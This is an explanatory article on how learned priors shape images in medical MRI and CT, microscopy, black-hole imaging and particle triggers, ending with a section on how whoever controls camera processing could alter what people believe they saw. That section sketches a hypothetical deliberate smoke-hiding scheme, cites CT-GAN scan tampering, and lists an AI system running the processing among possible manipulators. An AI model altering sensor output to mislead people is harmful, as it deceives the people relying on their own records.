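Facebook's AI researchers and the hospital group NYU Langone Health organised the fastMRI challenge, an early public test of these methods. For the 2020 round, they took complete brain scans, deleted most of the k-space lines and asked teams to reconstruct the images. One track kept about a quarter of the lines and another about an eighth. A third tested the models on scanners from manufacturers whose data was not in the training set. The organisers had the complete scans, so they knew what each image should look like.

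The entries were first ranked by structural similarity, a standard score for how closely two images match, and radiologists then judged the leading ones. Iagaru and colleagues note that even some of the highest-ranked entries contained hallucinations. One showed a blood vessel that the patient did not have, and another showed a bright line that resembled a fluid-filled cleft in the brain. A false vessel changes so few pixels that it hardly affects a score averaged over the whole image.

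The challenge is now six years old, and eightfold acceleration is well beyond ordinary practice, since Haller puts commercial products at twofold to fourfold. The test was also easier than a real fast scan in one respect, because the shortened data came from the same scan as the full data, so the patient could not have moved between the two.

### Deep Resolve Boost in use

*Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology* (2026), by Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, compared accelerated brain scans with standard ones. According to results quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, the accelerated images were of good or fair quality in 94.5% of cases, and quality was the same as or better than in the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences (series of images that each bring out a particular property of the tissue). But artifacts, which are features that do not correspond to the patient's anatomy, were more pronounced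 in 27.3% of the accelerated sequences, and new ones appeared in 84.8%. Structures such as the hippocampus and the brainstem were harder to make out.

These results are compatible, because a rating of quality mostly reflects noise and sharpness, and a sharp image can still be wrong. In the 84.8% figure, a "newly introduced" artifact is one that appeared in the accelerated image but not in the standard one. It could be a faint band that any radiologist would ignore, so the figure is not the rate of false diagnoses. Some of the artifacts may also come from patient movement rather than the network, since the two images come from separate scans. Judging that would also require knowing how often the standard image had an artifact that the accelerated one lacked, which the quoted figures don't include.

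Some artifacts were more serious. In two patients, the temporal lobes showed bright areas that Hakim and colleagues describe as "potentially mimicking pathologic signal abnormalities". Other sequences from the same examinations, including detailed 3D images, showed no lesions there. This check worked because the other sequences were separate measurements, and the 3D images had probably not been processed by the same network, which was trained on 2D slices. If a hospital used one model to accelerate every sequence, agreement between sequences would be weaker evidence.

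*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes a convincing false finding in Bern, where a 30-year-old man had his painful right hip scanned twice in one session. The conventional scan took 3 minutes 3 seconds and showed an intact joint. The scan reconstructed with Deep Resolve Boost took 2 minutes 3 seconds and showed cartilage peeling away from the bone, along with a more diffuse defect at the top of the thigh bone.

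The defects ran unbroken through at least 11 neighbouring slices, about 2 centimetres of the joint. Radiologists normally take such continuity as a sign that a finding is real, because random noise rarely repeats from slice to slice. But neighbouring slices look alike, so a model that makes a mistake in one will probably make it in the next. In that case, the 11 slices provide little more evidence than a single slice would.

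Bosbach and colleagues treat the conventional image as correct, a reasonable but uncertain assumption. The accelerated scan had much finer resolution, with pixels about a quarter of the area, and in principle a finer scan can reveal a defect that a coarser one blurs. They report no operation in which anyone looked at the cartilage directly. They also describe only one patient, so the case can't show how often this happens.

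### What patients gain

AuntMinnie's *Deep-learning accelerated brain MRI improves stroke lesion detection* reports a study of 211 patients with suspected stroke, which doctors confirmed in 79 of them. A full conventional examination took 14 minutes 18 seconds, and the accelerated one took 3 minutes 4 seconds. The main result was that the two examinations were interchangeable to within a margin of 5%, although the headline implies that the faster one found more strokes. The shorter examination is a large improvement for a patient who may be losing brain tissue by the minute, or who can't lie still for a quarter of an hour.

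Shorter scans can be more accurate because patients move less. Slow scans blurred by movement are also misleading, and some patients give up before the scan ends. Comparisons that use only completed conventional scans leave out these failures and understate the benefit of shorter scans. Haller also cites shorter waiting lists, lower costs and the chance to improve images from old scanners without replacing them.

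Learned processing may also help doctors see what the scanner did measure. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, studied 47 patients, 21 of whom had cancer that had spread to the brain. They made two sets of images from each patient's raw data, one with a network that reduces noise and the other with a newer network that also sharpens the images. Three readers looked for tumours without knowing which set they had. Their average score on a combined measure of detection, where 1 is perfect, was 0.842 with the newer network and 0.797 with the older one.

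Both sets came from the same readings, so the newer network presumably just made the existing information easier to use. But the readers did not clearly find more of the 117 tumours. With the newer network, one found 92 instead of 95, another 107 instead of 102 and the third 81 instead of 76, and none of these differences was statistically significant. All three marked fewer false tumours per patient, but the difference was significant for only one. The overall improvement only just reached significance. The study compares one learned method with another, so it can't show whether either is better than conventional reconstruction.

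Ruff and colleagues compared AI-processed images with conventional ones in 33 patients who had just had brain tumours removed. The AI-processed scans took 29% less time on the stronger type of scanner and 42% less on the weaker one. A neuroradiologist, a neurosurgeon, a neuro-oncologist and a radiotherapist all preferred them. In the AI-processed images from the weaker scanner, the doctors, especially the neurosurgeon, also saw leftover tumour in more patients.

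The conventional images may have hidden some tumour, or the new ones may have made scar tissue look like tumour. Two sets of impressions aren't enough to tell which. The reconstruction also may not explain the whole difference, because some of the conventional images on the weaker scanner used a different type of scan. Whether tumour remains matters a good deal to the patient, because it can mean a second operation or more radiation.

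In another study, Haller describes 33 patients with 94 brain metastases, five of which readers missed on accelerated images. Readers were most likely to miss tumours under 4 millimetres that took up little contrast agent. The scan used unusual settings that lowered resolution without saving any time, so the study may exaggerate the problem. Missing a tiny tumour may not change the treatment if the patient has many others, but it would if that tumour were the only one.

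### Low-dose CT

A CT scanner counts how many X-rays get through the body along each of many paths. If a fraction T gets through, the total absorption along that path is −ln T. Software combines the totals from all the paths to calculate the absorption at each point. The conventional method, filtered back projection, does this by a fixed rule.

Low-dose CT usually keeps all the paths and sends fewer X-rays along each. X-rays arrive as separate particles, so an expected count of N varies by about √N. A count of 10,000 varies by 1%. Cutting the dose by 65% lowers the count to 3,500, which varies by 1.7%. Many slightly different bodies could have produced these counts, and a small tumour may differ from the liver around it by less than the noise. A network trained on CT scans can produce a smooth image from the counts, but it has to separate faint spots that are noise from those that are real.

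In *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases* (2022), Jensen and colleagues at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas tested how this technique affects readers of the scans. They scanned 51 patients with colorectal cancer twice in a single breath-hold, once at the standard dose with conventional reconstruction and once at a 65% lower dose with deep learning reconstruction. Three radiologists rated the low-dose images as better looking. But of the 65 liver lesions that were 5 millimetres across or smaller, readers detected 63 on the standard images and only 47 on the low-dose ones. Detection of larger lesions did not differ.

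The dose changed along with the reconstruction, so the lesions may be missing because the weaker X-rays didn't record them, not because the network erased them. But a conventional low-dose image would have looked grainy, which radiologists take as a sign that small things could be hidden. The learned reconstruction removed that grain.

The false bowel loops that Granstedt and colleagues showed are weaker evidence about low-dose scanning, because the model enlarged a finished image instead of working from noisy counts. But identifying the loops as false required a reference image, which a patient who has a low-dose scan doesn't have. Making one would require the extra X-rays that the low-dose scan was meant to avoid. Granstedt and colleagues point out, however, that the usual safety principle, to keep the dose as low as reasonably achievable, still requires an image good enough for the diagnosis,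 so it allows a higher dose for a large patient.

### Clearance and advice

In the United States, reconstruction software usually reaches hospitals through 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show the FDA that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, meaning it has the same purpose and is as safe and effective. For this kind of software, the evidence is typically scans of test objects with known contents and comparisons of sample images. The maker does not normally have to run a trial that follows patients to see whether doctors missed anything. Deep Resolve Boost has FDA clearance, so clearance does not rule out artifacts like those Hakim and colleagues found.

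Published research only partly fills this gap. Haller and his co-authors asked the makers of certified MRI products for peer-reviewed studies and collected 93. In 94% of them, people rated how the images looked. Only 29% clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions, and only 22% did among studies of the scanner makers' own products. The makers supplied the list, so it probably omits few studies that favour them.

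The review concludes that hallucinations, a term it also uses for lesions that disappear, are "probably rare" at the acceleration recommended for practice. But it also says that researchers have hardly investigated them, which makes that conclusion less certain. The review notes that radiologists had similar fears about compressed sensing, an older way of skipping measurements that relies on a hand-written prior, and that it is now routine. The comparison is fair but limited, because a network can change with the next software update, unlike a hand-written prior.

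They advise hospitals to make their own critical assessments of these products and ask radiological societies to set criteria for assessing them. They also want studies across several hospitals and manufacturers that look specifically for small lesions and artifacts. Granstedt and colleagues would add test sets in which later follow-up has established what disease each patient had. Without such follow-up, a study can show that two images agree but not that either is correct.

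Haller's review also warns about comparisons over time, because learned reconstruction slightly changes the contrast between tissues, which can bias software that measures brain volume. If a patient's last scan was conventional and this year's is accelerated, part of an apparent change in the brain could come from the new reconstruction software.

Some radiologists already combine AI-accelerated and conventional scans. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* found no clear case of acceleration hiding disease, although it did find vertical bands that appeared only in the AI-processed images. Colleagues at the same institution still worried about hidden disease and preferred to keep some conventional sequences in each examination. The researchers suggest accelerating T2-weighted images, on which fluid looks bright, and keeping the conventional method for STIR, a sequence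 that suppresses the signal from fat. This saves less time than accelerating both, but it gives the radiologist at least one image without errors introduced by the network.

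## Microscopes, telescopes and particle detectors

Nobody can check a picture of a protein or a black hole by looking at the object directly, as a surgeon can sometimes check a scan by looking inside the patient. Scientists need other ways to tell which parts of the picture come from the instrument's measurements and which come from assumptions built into the software.

### Denoising and virtual staining

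Microscope images of living cells are often noisy because researchers have to keep the light weak. In fluorescence microscopy, a laser makes dyes or proteins in the cell glow, but strong laser light fades the glow and harms the cell. A neural network trained on pairs of noisy and clear images can clean up a dim image, but it might also add a cell where there was only noise.

*Cellpose3* describes software that cleans images so that a program can outline the cells in them. In the paper's tests, the program outlined about as many false cells in the cleaned images as in the noisy originals. This is reassuring for counting cells, but less so for studying the shape of a structure inside one. *Comparison of deep learning approaches for extreme low-SNR image restoration* warns that tiny distortions can change the biological interpretation of an image while hardly affecting the usual quality scores.

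Virtual staining relies more on the network. Pathologists normally dye a thin slice of tissue so that cell nuclei and other structures stand out. In virtual staining, a microscope photographs the undyed slice, often by the faint glow that tissue gives off naturally, and a network predicts what the dyed slice would look like. This saves time and chemicals and leaves the tissue available for other tests.

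Virtual staining by AI can be about as useful as real dye. In *Label-Free Virtual HER2 Immunohistochemical Staining of Breast Tissue using Deep Learning*, three pathologists graded 12 breast tissue slides for HER2, a protein that affects the choice of cancer treatment, without knowing which images were virtual. They gave the correct grade in 22 of 36 readings of the virtual images and 19 of 36 of the chemically dyed ones. The difference is too small to show that virtual staining is better, and the pathologists often misgraded the dyed images, so real dye is an imperfect standard too.

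Individual images can still be wrong. *Deep learning-enabled virtual multiplexed immunostaining of label-free tissue for vascular invasion assessment* (2025) compared virtual and chemical stains for ERG, which marks the cells that line blood vessels, in 39 pairs of images. Pathologists generally found that the virtual images matched the chemical ones, but in one pair the virtual stain missed most of the cells that the chemical stain marked. The stain is meant to help show whether a tumour has grown into a blood vessel, so such an error could be serious.

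Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, tested whether pathologists notice such errors. They produced faulty images with networks whose training they had stopped too early. Three pathologists judged kidney images from good and poor networks without seeing the chemically dyed versions, and accepted some of the faulty images because the false details looked realistic. In a separate case, the dyed tissue of a lung transplant patient contained many immune cells, a sign that the body was rejecting the lung. A poor network's image left out many of these cells and could have led a pathologist to conclude that there was no rejection.

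Huang and colleagues built a detector called AQuA to catch these failures. It converts a virtually stained image back into an undyed one, stains that again and repeats the cycle several times. Another network judges the original image from the resulting sequence. AQuA sorted about 2,100 kidney images into good and bad with 99.8% accuracy. But the researchers had labelled each image good or bad according to which network made it, so the figure mainly reflects how well AQuA recognises a badly trained network, not how often it would catch a single false cell produced by a well-trained one. A laboratory could check that by chemically dyeing a random sample of its slices, since virtual staining leaves the tissue undyed.

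### Einstein from noise

Software can produce a false structure from pure noise even without a neural network. The best-known demonstration comes from cryo-electron microscopy, which biologists use to work out the shapes of proteins. They freeze many copies of a molecule in thin ice and photograph them with a beam of electrons. The beam has to be weak to avoid destroying the molecules, so each image is mostly noise. Software lines up many of these images and averages them, often using a template, a guess at what the molecule looks like.

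*Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) analyses what happens if the images contain only noise and no molecule. The software shifts each image to the position where it best matches the template, and then averages the shifted images. If the template is a photograph of Albert Einstein, the average looks like him.

A two-pixel example shows why. Suppose each pixel is randomly 1 (bright) or −1 (dark), so four pictures are equally likely. The template is bright on the left and dark on the right, and the software may swap a picture's two pixels if that makes it match the template better.

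| Picture of noise | After alignment with the template |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Average: (0, 0) | Average: (0.5, −0.5) |

The noise cancels out in an average of the unaligned pictures, but alignment rotates every picture that happened to be bright on the right, so the average takes on the template's pattern. With a template that was bright on the right, the same four pictures would have produced (−0.5, 0.5).

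Collecting more images does not solve the problem. Balanov and colleagues describe a picture as a sum of striped patterns, as in an MRI scan. They prove that as the number of noise images grows, the positions of the stripes in the average approach those in the template, with a squared error inversely proportional to the number of images. Those positions largely determine edges and outlines. The strengths of the stripes need not match, so the average resembles Einstein but is not an exact copy of the template.

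The bias also persists when the images contain a faint signal. In *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, Yin and Ling (2026) studied a related kind of alignment and found that, under certain conditions, a weak signal of strength η changes the expected result by an amount of order η². Halving an already weak signal therefore cuts its influence to roughly a quarter, and most of the rest of the result comes from the template.

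This was the main issue in a dispute over a structure of an HIV molecule published in 2013. Critics questioned whether the images used to determine the structure contained the molecule or only noise.

A common check is to split the images into halves, process each separately and compare the results. This doesn't help if both halves use the same template, because in the two-pixel example each would give about (0.5, −0.5), and they would agree in the way two phones with the same learned model do. Starting the halves from different templates is better. Biologists also often blur the template first, so that sharp details in the average can't have come from it. Such details are convincing for much the same reason as the dots in Hacking's two microscopes, whose positions nobody could have predicted.

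The bias can enter earlier, when software searches large images for individual molecules. *Structure from Noise* (2025) shows that searching pure noise with a template can also produce a structure. If the software keeps only patches that look like the template, using a different template at the alignment stage won't remove the bias. Balanov and colleagues note that searches with neural networks may have the same problem. The training examples would then act as the template and would be harder to replace.

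### Four teams and a ring

Researchers faced a similar risk when they used the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, to make the first image of a black hole. General relativity predicts a bright ring around a dark centre, so they knew what they might find before they began.

Telescopes at five places observed the centre of the galaxy M87 in April 2017. Each pair of telescopes measures how well the scene matches stripes of one width and direction, much like a single reading in an MRI scan. Pairs that are farther apart measure narrower stripes. Five places make only ten pairs. The Earth's rotation changes the stripes that each pair measures, but large gaps remain, so a great many pictures fit the readings.

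The air above each telescope also delays its signal by an unknown amount. In the comparison between telescopes 1 and 2, this adds an error of θ₁ − θ₂. The researchers can remove these errors by adding up the comparisons around a triangle of telescopes:

(θ₁ − θ₂) + (θ₂ − θ₃) + (θ₃ − θ₁) = 0

What is left is called a closure phase. It contains information about the black hole that a delay at any one telescope can't change.

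*First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) describes how the collaboration turned these readings into a picture. Four teams worked separately for seven weeks and were not allowed to discuss their images or the quality of the data. Two teams mainly used CLEAN, an established method that builds a picture out of bright points. The other two used methods that adjust a grid of pixels to fit the readings while favouring properties such as smoothness. All four got a ring that was brighter in the south and about 40 microarcseconds across, roughly the size of an orange on the Moon as seen from Earth. The ring's thickness and brightness varied a lot between the teams' images.

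Separating the teams stopped them from copying each other, but it couldn't remove an expectation they all shared. The second stage was a better test for such an expectation. The researchers simulated the readings the telescopes would have recorded from four invented objects: a ring, a crescent, a filled disk and a pair of blobs. They then ran three imaging programs with many settings. For one program, they tried 37,500 combinations of settings, and only 1,572 both fitted the M87 readings and reproduced the invented objects well enough.

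They also chose the settings again without using the disk, and all three programs still drew the simulated disk as a disk. In Einstein from noise, by contrast, the result follows the template whatever the data contain. *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024), a philosophical study, concludes that the procedure would have produced a different image if the centre of M87 had looked rather different. Walton requires a photograph to depend on its scene in this way. But the invented objects were all compact and designed to give readings similar to M87's, so the tests don't cover every possible shape.

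The images also showed bright knots along the ring. The collaboration said it could neither confirm nor reject them, because they varied with the imaging method and its settings.

### Sharpening the ring

Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2023), in *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO*, later made a sharper image from the same observations. Their method, PRIMO, learned from more than 30,000 images of simulated black holes. It reduced them to 20 basic patterns and looked for the mixture that best fitted the telescope readings. In the simulations, certain broad features tend to occur with certain fine ones, so PRIMO can use the broad features the telescopes measured to predict fine ones they didn't.

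The new ring was less than half as thick as the earlier estimate. Its diameter, 41.5 microarcseconds, was within the range that earlier methods had found. The diameter is more reliable than the thickness because it follows almost directly from the distance between telescopes at which the signal first drops to a minimum. The thickness depends on readings from telescopes that are farther apart. There are few of these readings, so the simulations have more influence on the result. Software assumptions also affected the thickness in the older image. Medeiros and colleagues point out that in some of the earlier methods, it depended mainly on how strongly the software favoured properties such as smoothness.

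PRIMO's image also has a faint extension at the bottom that changes with the number of patterns used. Medeiros and colleagues say it may be real but is "not required by the data".

PRIMO can't independently test whether M87 has a ring, because all its training images show black holes. PRIMO's developers justified this choice by pointing to the ring that more general methods had already found. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, add that the mass of the simulated black holes came partly from the 2019 analysis of the same observations. This probably affects the measured diameter of the ring less than it might seem, since PRIMO can stretch or shrink its patterns to fit the readings.

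Doboszewski and Elder think that astronomers can trust a learned method without understanding how it works, if they can check it in other ways. The training examples should cover a wide range of possibilities, and researchers should keep track of the biases those examples introduce. They should first test the method on objects already studied with other methods. For anything new, its results should agree with those of independent methods. This agreement matters most for the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, because none of the simulations in the Event Horizon Telescope collaboration's 2022 analysis matched all 11 observational constraints. A network trained only on those simulations would learn from examples already known to be wrong in some respect.

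### What outsiders did with the data

The Event Horizon Telescope collaboration published its calibrated readings so other researchers could make their own images. It says four independent analyses found the ring in M87. Miyoshi and colleagues, who had disputed the ring after their own analysis, replied in *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (2022) that three of the four were not really independent.

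There is a similar dispute about the Milky Way's black hole. *An independent hybrid imaging of Sgr A\** (2024) applied traditional methods to the public data and produced a shape stretched from east to west instead of the ring the collaboration had found. The new image fitted the signal strengths better, with errors about half as large. It fitted the closure quantities, which cancel out errors at individual telescopes, about as well as the ring did. The better fit to signal strengths is only modest evidence for the new shape, because imaging software can partly adjust each telescope's calibration to suit the picture it is making.

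The reanalysis also argues that the gaps between the telescopes could produce a ring of about 50 microarcseconds even from a single point of light or noise. This is a more serious objection, because several methods could then agree on a false ring. The disk test is good evidence against it in M87's case, since the programs did not turn the disk into a ring. The Milky Way's black hole is harder to photograph because its appearance changes during a night's observation, so its ring is less certain.

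Publishing the data has not settled these disputes, but it lets critics test a specific explanation for the ring. Their images are still not fully independent of the collaboration's, because the public readings had already been calibrated, and a calibration mistake could affect everyone who uses them.

### Choosing which collisions to keep

Particle physicists can't publish all their readings because they can't store them all. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, makes bunches of protons cross about 40 million times a second. At CMS, one of the collider's large detectors, a system called the Level-1 trigger selects about 100,000 of these crossings a second, or one in 400, and has 3.8 microseconds for each decision, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). A second stage then discards most of the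 selected crossings before the rest are stored permanently.

The detector's electronics hold a collision's readings only until the trigger keeps or rejects them, then reuse the memory for later events. If the trigger wrongly rejects a collision, the raw data is lost, so physicists can't reprocess it the way a phone's owner can reprocess a doubtful picture from saved raw data. They can collide more protons, but the outcome of each collision is partly random, so they can't repeat the one they lost.

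Most triggers follow fixed rules, such as keeping an event if its sprays of particles carry enough total energy. These rules work well for the phenomena physicists had in mind when they wrote them. To catch other phenomena, CMS added two learned triggers, AXOL1TL and CICADA, which look for unusual events of any kind. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, reports that the two triggers ran throughout 2024 and selected more than four billion events.

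Both triggers rely on a type of network that learns to compress ordinary events and rebuild them. It rebuilds unusual events badly, because it has seen few like them. Since 2025, AXOL1TL has scored each event by its squared error, according to *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation" LHCP26, 20/05/2026* (2026):

score = Σ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

The x values describe the event, and the x′ values are the network's reconstruction of them. Suppose an ordinary event has energies of 20 and 30, and the network returns 21 and 29. The score is 1 + 1 = 2. If an unusual event has energies of 5 and 90 and the network returns 15 and 60, the score is 100 + 900 = 1,000, and the trigger keeps the event. *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) gives AXOL1TL's calculation time as 50 billionths of a second.

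A CMS trigger uses a learned prior more safely than a phone camera does. In the Samsung moon test, the software made an out-of-place grey square look more like the moon. The trigger saves events that don't match its prior, and physicists receive the detector's readings rather than the network's version of them.

The prior still determines what counts as unusual. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) found that the two triggers tend to select events with many particles or jets. They might therefore give an unusual event with only a few a low score and discard it. Physicists can't detect such losses from the events that the triggers kept.

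To measure what the trigger misses, physicists need zero-bias data, a random sample of events that CMS keeps whatever they contain. They can run the trigger on this sample and count the events it would have rejected. If the sample contains 1,000 events of some kind and the trigger would have kept 800, it misses about 20% of such events, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. CMS also trains both networks on zero-bias data, so that its other triggers don't determine which events the networks learn to classify as ordinary.

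Physicists can learn little about very rare events from a random sample. If a billion random events include none of a certain kind, physicists can be 95% confident only that such events make up fewer than about three in a billion. At 40 million crossings a second, there could still be about 10,000 a day, and the trigger could be missing all of them. Physicists have to simulate rare phenomena to estimate how often the trigger misses them, so they can test only for phenomena that somebody has thought of.

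Physicists can also check whether a learned method finds something they already know is there. Vami describes how a related method, applied to stored data, picked out top quarks without information about which events contained them. The physicists could estimate the top quark's mass from the events it selected. This is good evidence that such methods can find an unfamiliar particle in recorded data, but it can't show what the triggers have already discarded.

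## Using the processing to shape what people believe they witnessed

Physicists at CMS can estimate what their trigger discards because they built it and keep a random sample of events for comparison. A phone's owner didn't build her camera's processing and can't keep a similar sample to check it against, so somebody who controls the processing could use it to change what she believes she saw.

The grey skies in phone pictures of San Francisco in 2020 were an accident. Nobody seems to have wanted people to think the air was clear, but a deliberate attempt could have produced the same pictures. It is therefore hard to infer intent from one picture, but comparing many can help, because an accidental error appears wherever that kind of scene does. If phones removed the smoke around one company's refinery but left similar smoke everywhere else, the removal would probably not be an accident.

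Some cases would fall between accident and deliberate deception. An engineer might find an unintentional error, and her employer might leave it in because correcting it would annoy a large customer or a government. The pictures would be just as false as if someone had written the code to deceive.

### Who can change the processing

| Who | What they can change | What they can't easily change |
|---|---|---|
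| Device maker | Processing on every device it still updates | Other makers' devices |
| Platform | Pictures, sound and video that users send through it | The copy on the user's own device |
| Network operator | Unencrypted traffic, and the quality of any connection | The content of encrypted calls |
| State | Whatever it can make companies do, plus its own sensors | Companies and sensors beyond its reach |
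| Intruder | The systems they have broken into | Devices that accept only the maker's signed software |
| AI system that runs the processing | Any settings, models or files it has permission to alter | Readings that reach people by another route |

Phone and camera makers already vary their software by region. Some sell the same camera with more vivid colours in certain regions, and Apple leaves the Taiwanese flag out of the emoji on iPhones set to mainland China. Anyone can discover the missing flag by comparing two phones, but a regional difference in how cameras process distant smoke would be harder to find because two phones seldom photograph the same view at the same moment.

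Platforms can change a recording after its owner has approved it, as YouTube did with Shorts. A network operator can't rewrite an encrypted call. It can drop packets, which leaves more gaps for the receiving phone's model to fill, but it can't choose the sounds the model fills them with.

A state can often work through companies instead of tampering with the sensors. The US government, for example, asked Planet to withhold its satellite images of the Middle East.

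Intruders have tampered with sensor readings. Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while feeding the plant's monitoring systems normal readings it had recorded earlier. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, showed that medical scans could be altered too. With a hospital's permission, they attached a small device to its network and intercepted CT scans. They also used a neural network to add lung tumours to some scans and remove them from others, and radiologists who did not know about the tampering accepted nearly all the changes.

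### How it differs from publishing a fake

A person who sees a fake picture online can ask who made it, search for the original or decide not to trust strangers' pictures. These habits don't help if her own camera changes a picture before she sees it, because she took it herself and there may be no other version. Such changes also affect people who distrust the news and go to look for themselves.

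In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues draw a similar distinction between deepfakes and AI edits of real pictures. They suggest that people may be wary of obvious fakes but less aware of slight changes to records of their own experiences.

Manipulation through a phone's processing could be harder to investigate than a published fake, which fact-checkers can examine for weeks. An update can change the processing overnight, and another can change it back, so a laboratory that tests the phone in April may not be testing the software people used in March. A phone also usually has access to the time, its location and its owner's account, so its software could treat one neighbourhood, or one journalist, differently from everyone else.

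The processing can also leave things out. Viewers might question a gun that processing has added, but they have no reason to look again when it has removed a column of smoke. Fact-checkers may miss the removal too, because they mostly start from pictures that are spreading, and few people share a picture of an ordinary clear sky.

For some purposes, a fake still works better than manipulating a camera's processing, which requires access to the software and has to work with whatever is in front of the camera. Somebody who wants the public to see a politician take a bribe, for example, would find it much easier to generate a video and post it.

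### Smoke on the horizon

Suppose a chemical warehouse burns 20 kilometres from a town, and the wind carries the smoke along a range of hills, so nobody in the town smells it. A resident notices a dull band across the hills and zooms in with her phone. By default, the phone removes haze from distant views, a feature its maker added because people like crisp pictures of mountains.

A standard formula for haze is

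I = Jt + A(1 − t)

Here J is the brightness a hill would have in clear air, t is the share of its light that gets through the smoke, A is the brightness of the smoke itself and I is what the camera receives. If J is 60, t is 0.4 and A is 180, the camera receives 24 + 108 = 132. Software that estimates A and t correctly can reverse the calculation:

(132 − 108) / 0.4 = 60

The picture now shows the hill accurately, as it would look on a clear day, but misrepresents the air, which is what the resident wanted to know about. A learned model may also remove the haze, without an explicit formula, if it was trained on hazy views paired with clear ones.

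If the phone also processes the live preview, she sees clear hills on the screen and may decide that her window was dirty. Her neighbours have the same phone, so their pictures match hers, but because the same processing produced them all, together they are little better evidence than one picture. The phone saves only the finished picture, so when an official says the following week that no smoke reached the hills, everybody's saved photos support him.

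So far this is an accident, but the maker could do it deliberately just by strengthening the setting within 50 kilometres of the warehouse for two days. An investigator who bought the same phone a week later would find an ordinary feature that works well on mountains. No single picture would reveal the change, because many phones would remove that much haze anyway.

The scheme's weakness is that the resident can lower the phone and look at the sky. People noticed the grey pictures in 2020 because they could see that the sky was orange. Removing smoke from a picture would work best when the smoke was too faint or far away to judge by eye, or when people were watching through a camera somewhere else. Hiding the smoke for a few hours might be enough if the aim was to delay an evacuation or get past a vote.

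### Pictures, belief and memory

*People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* reports experimental evidence that people believed false headlines more when the accompanying AI-generated image looked realistic and seemed to provide strong evidence. It also reports preliminary evidence that paying attention to the image's properties lowered belief in the headlines.

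The resident's case also involves memory, because she saw the dull band before she looked at her phone. In *A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Lies*, Wade, Garry and colleagues (2002) tested whether a picture could create a memory of an event that never happened. They recruited 20 adults whose relatives supplied childhood photographs and confirmed that the participants had never been in a hot-air balloon. They pasted each participant into a photograph of a balloon ride, mixed it with real family pictures and interviewed the participant about all of them three times. By the end, 10 of the 20 had a complete or partial memory of the ride.

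The interviewers also asked people to picture the event, which can itself create false memories, so the photograph was not the only influence. A false story can also create them without any picture. The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus's 1995 "lost in the mall" study placed what Longreads (2026) describes as a fabricated paragraph among real family memories. A quarter of the participants came to remember being lost in a shopping mall, and a larger replication found 35%.

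Loftus also co-wrote *Synthetic Human Memories*, which used smaller changes. Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave 200 people two minutes to look through 24 photographs, including pictures of a wedding and of politicians. The participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes and saw a second set with the label "AI-enhanced image". Depending on the group, this set contained the same photographs, edited versions, five-second videos made from the originals or videos made from the edited versions. The researchers had edited 12 of the pictures, for example by adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice. Finally, they asked the participants what had been in the *original* pictures.

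| Second set | False memories | False answers out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 18.9% | 2.3 |
| Videos of original photographs | 23.7% | 2.8 |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 3.8 |
| Videos of edited photographs | 38.7% | 4.6 |

The control group, who saw the originals twice, still got almost a fifth of the answers wrong. Compared with them, people who saw edited photographs gave about 1.5 more false answers, and people who saw videos of the edited photographs gave about 2.4 more. The share of "unsure" answers hardly changed. People who saw the videos were about 1.2 times as confident in their false memories as the control group was in theirs. Changes to the surroundings, which can include smoke, produced the largest relative increase in false answers, to 2.2 times the control group's rate.

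The effect occurred despite the label, but all four groups saw the label, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. People also took the test only minutes after seeing the second set, and some may have answered from the pictures freshest in their minds. The result doesn't establish that they would still have been wrong a month later. In a New Scientist article, which Postimees translated into Estonian as *Tehisaru loodud pildid võivad meie mälu tuksi keerata*, Philip Beaman of the University of Reading said the psychology was not new, although AI had made such editing fast and easy. Samantha Chan, one of the study's researchers, said in the same article that the worst case would be automatic editing without the user's knowledge.

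The Washington Post covered this study and newer work in October 2026. According to IT之家's *研究发现：AI 可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件*, a Chinese summary of that report, researchers caution that deepfake videos do not consistently create more false memories than plain text does.

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed people an animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later gave them an AI-generated text summary. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), the car approached either a stop sign or a yield sign, and participants read the summary 24 to 48 hours after the video. Among those whose summary named the correct sign, 83.6% remembered it correctly, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong one. If those two signs were the only choices, the second group did slightly worse than guessing. It made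 no significant difference whether the researchers said a person or an AI had written the summary.

This experiment tested a single detail, and the researchers chose which summaries would contain the error. They also examined 20 summaries that ChatGPT and Gemini had produced from two short videos, and 19 left out the collision, according to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*. The omissions were unintentional, but they show that an automatic account can leave out the most important event in a scene. Someone who had not watched the video would have no reason to ask about it.

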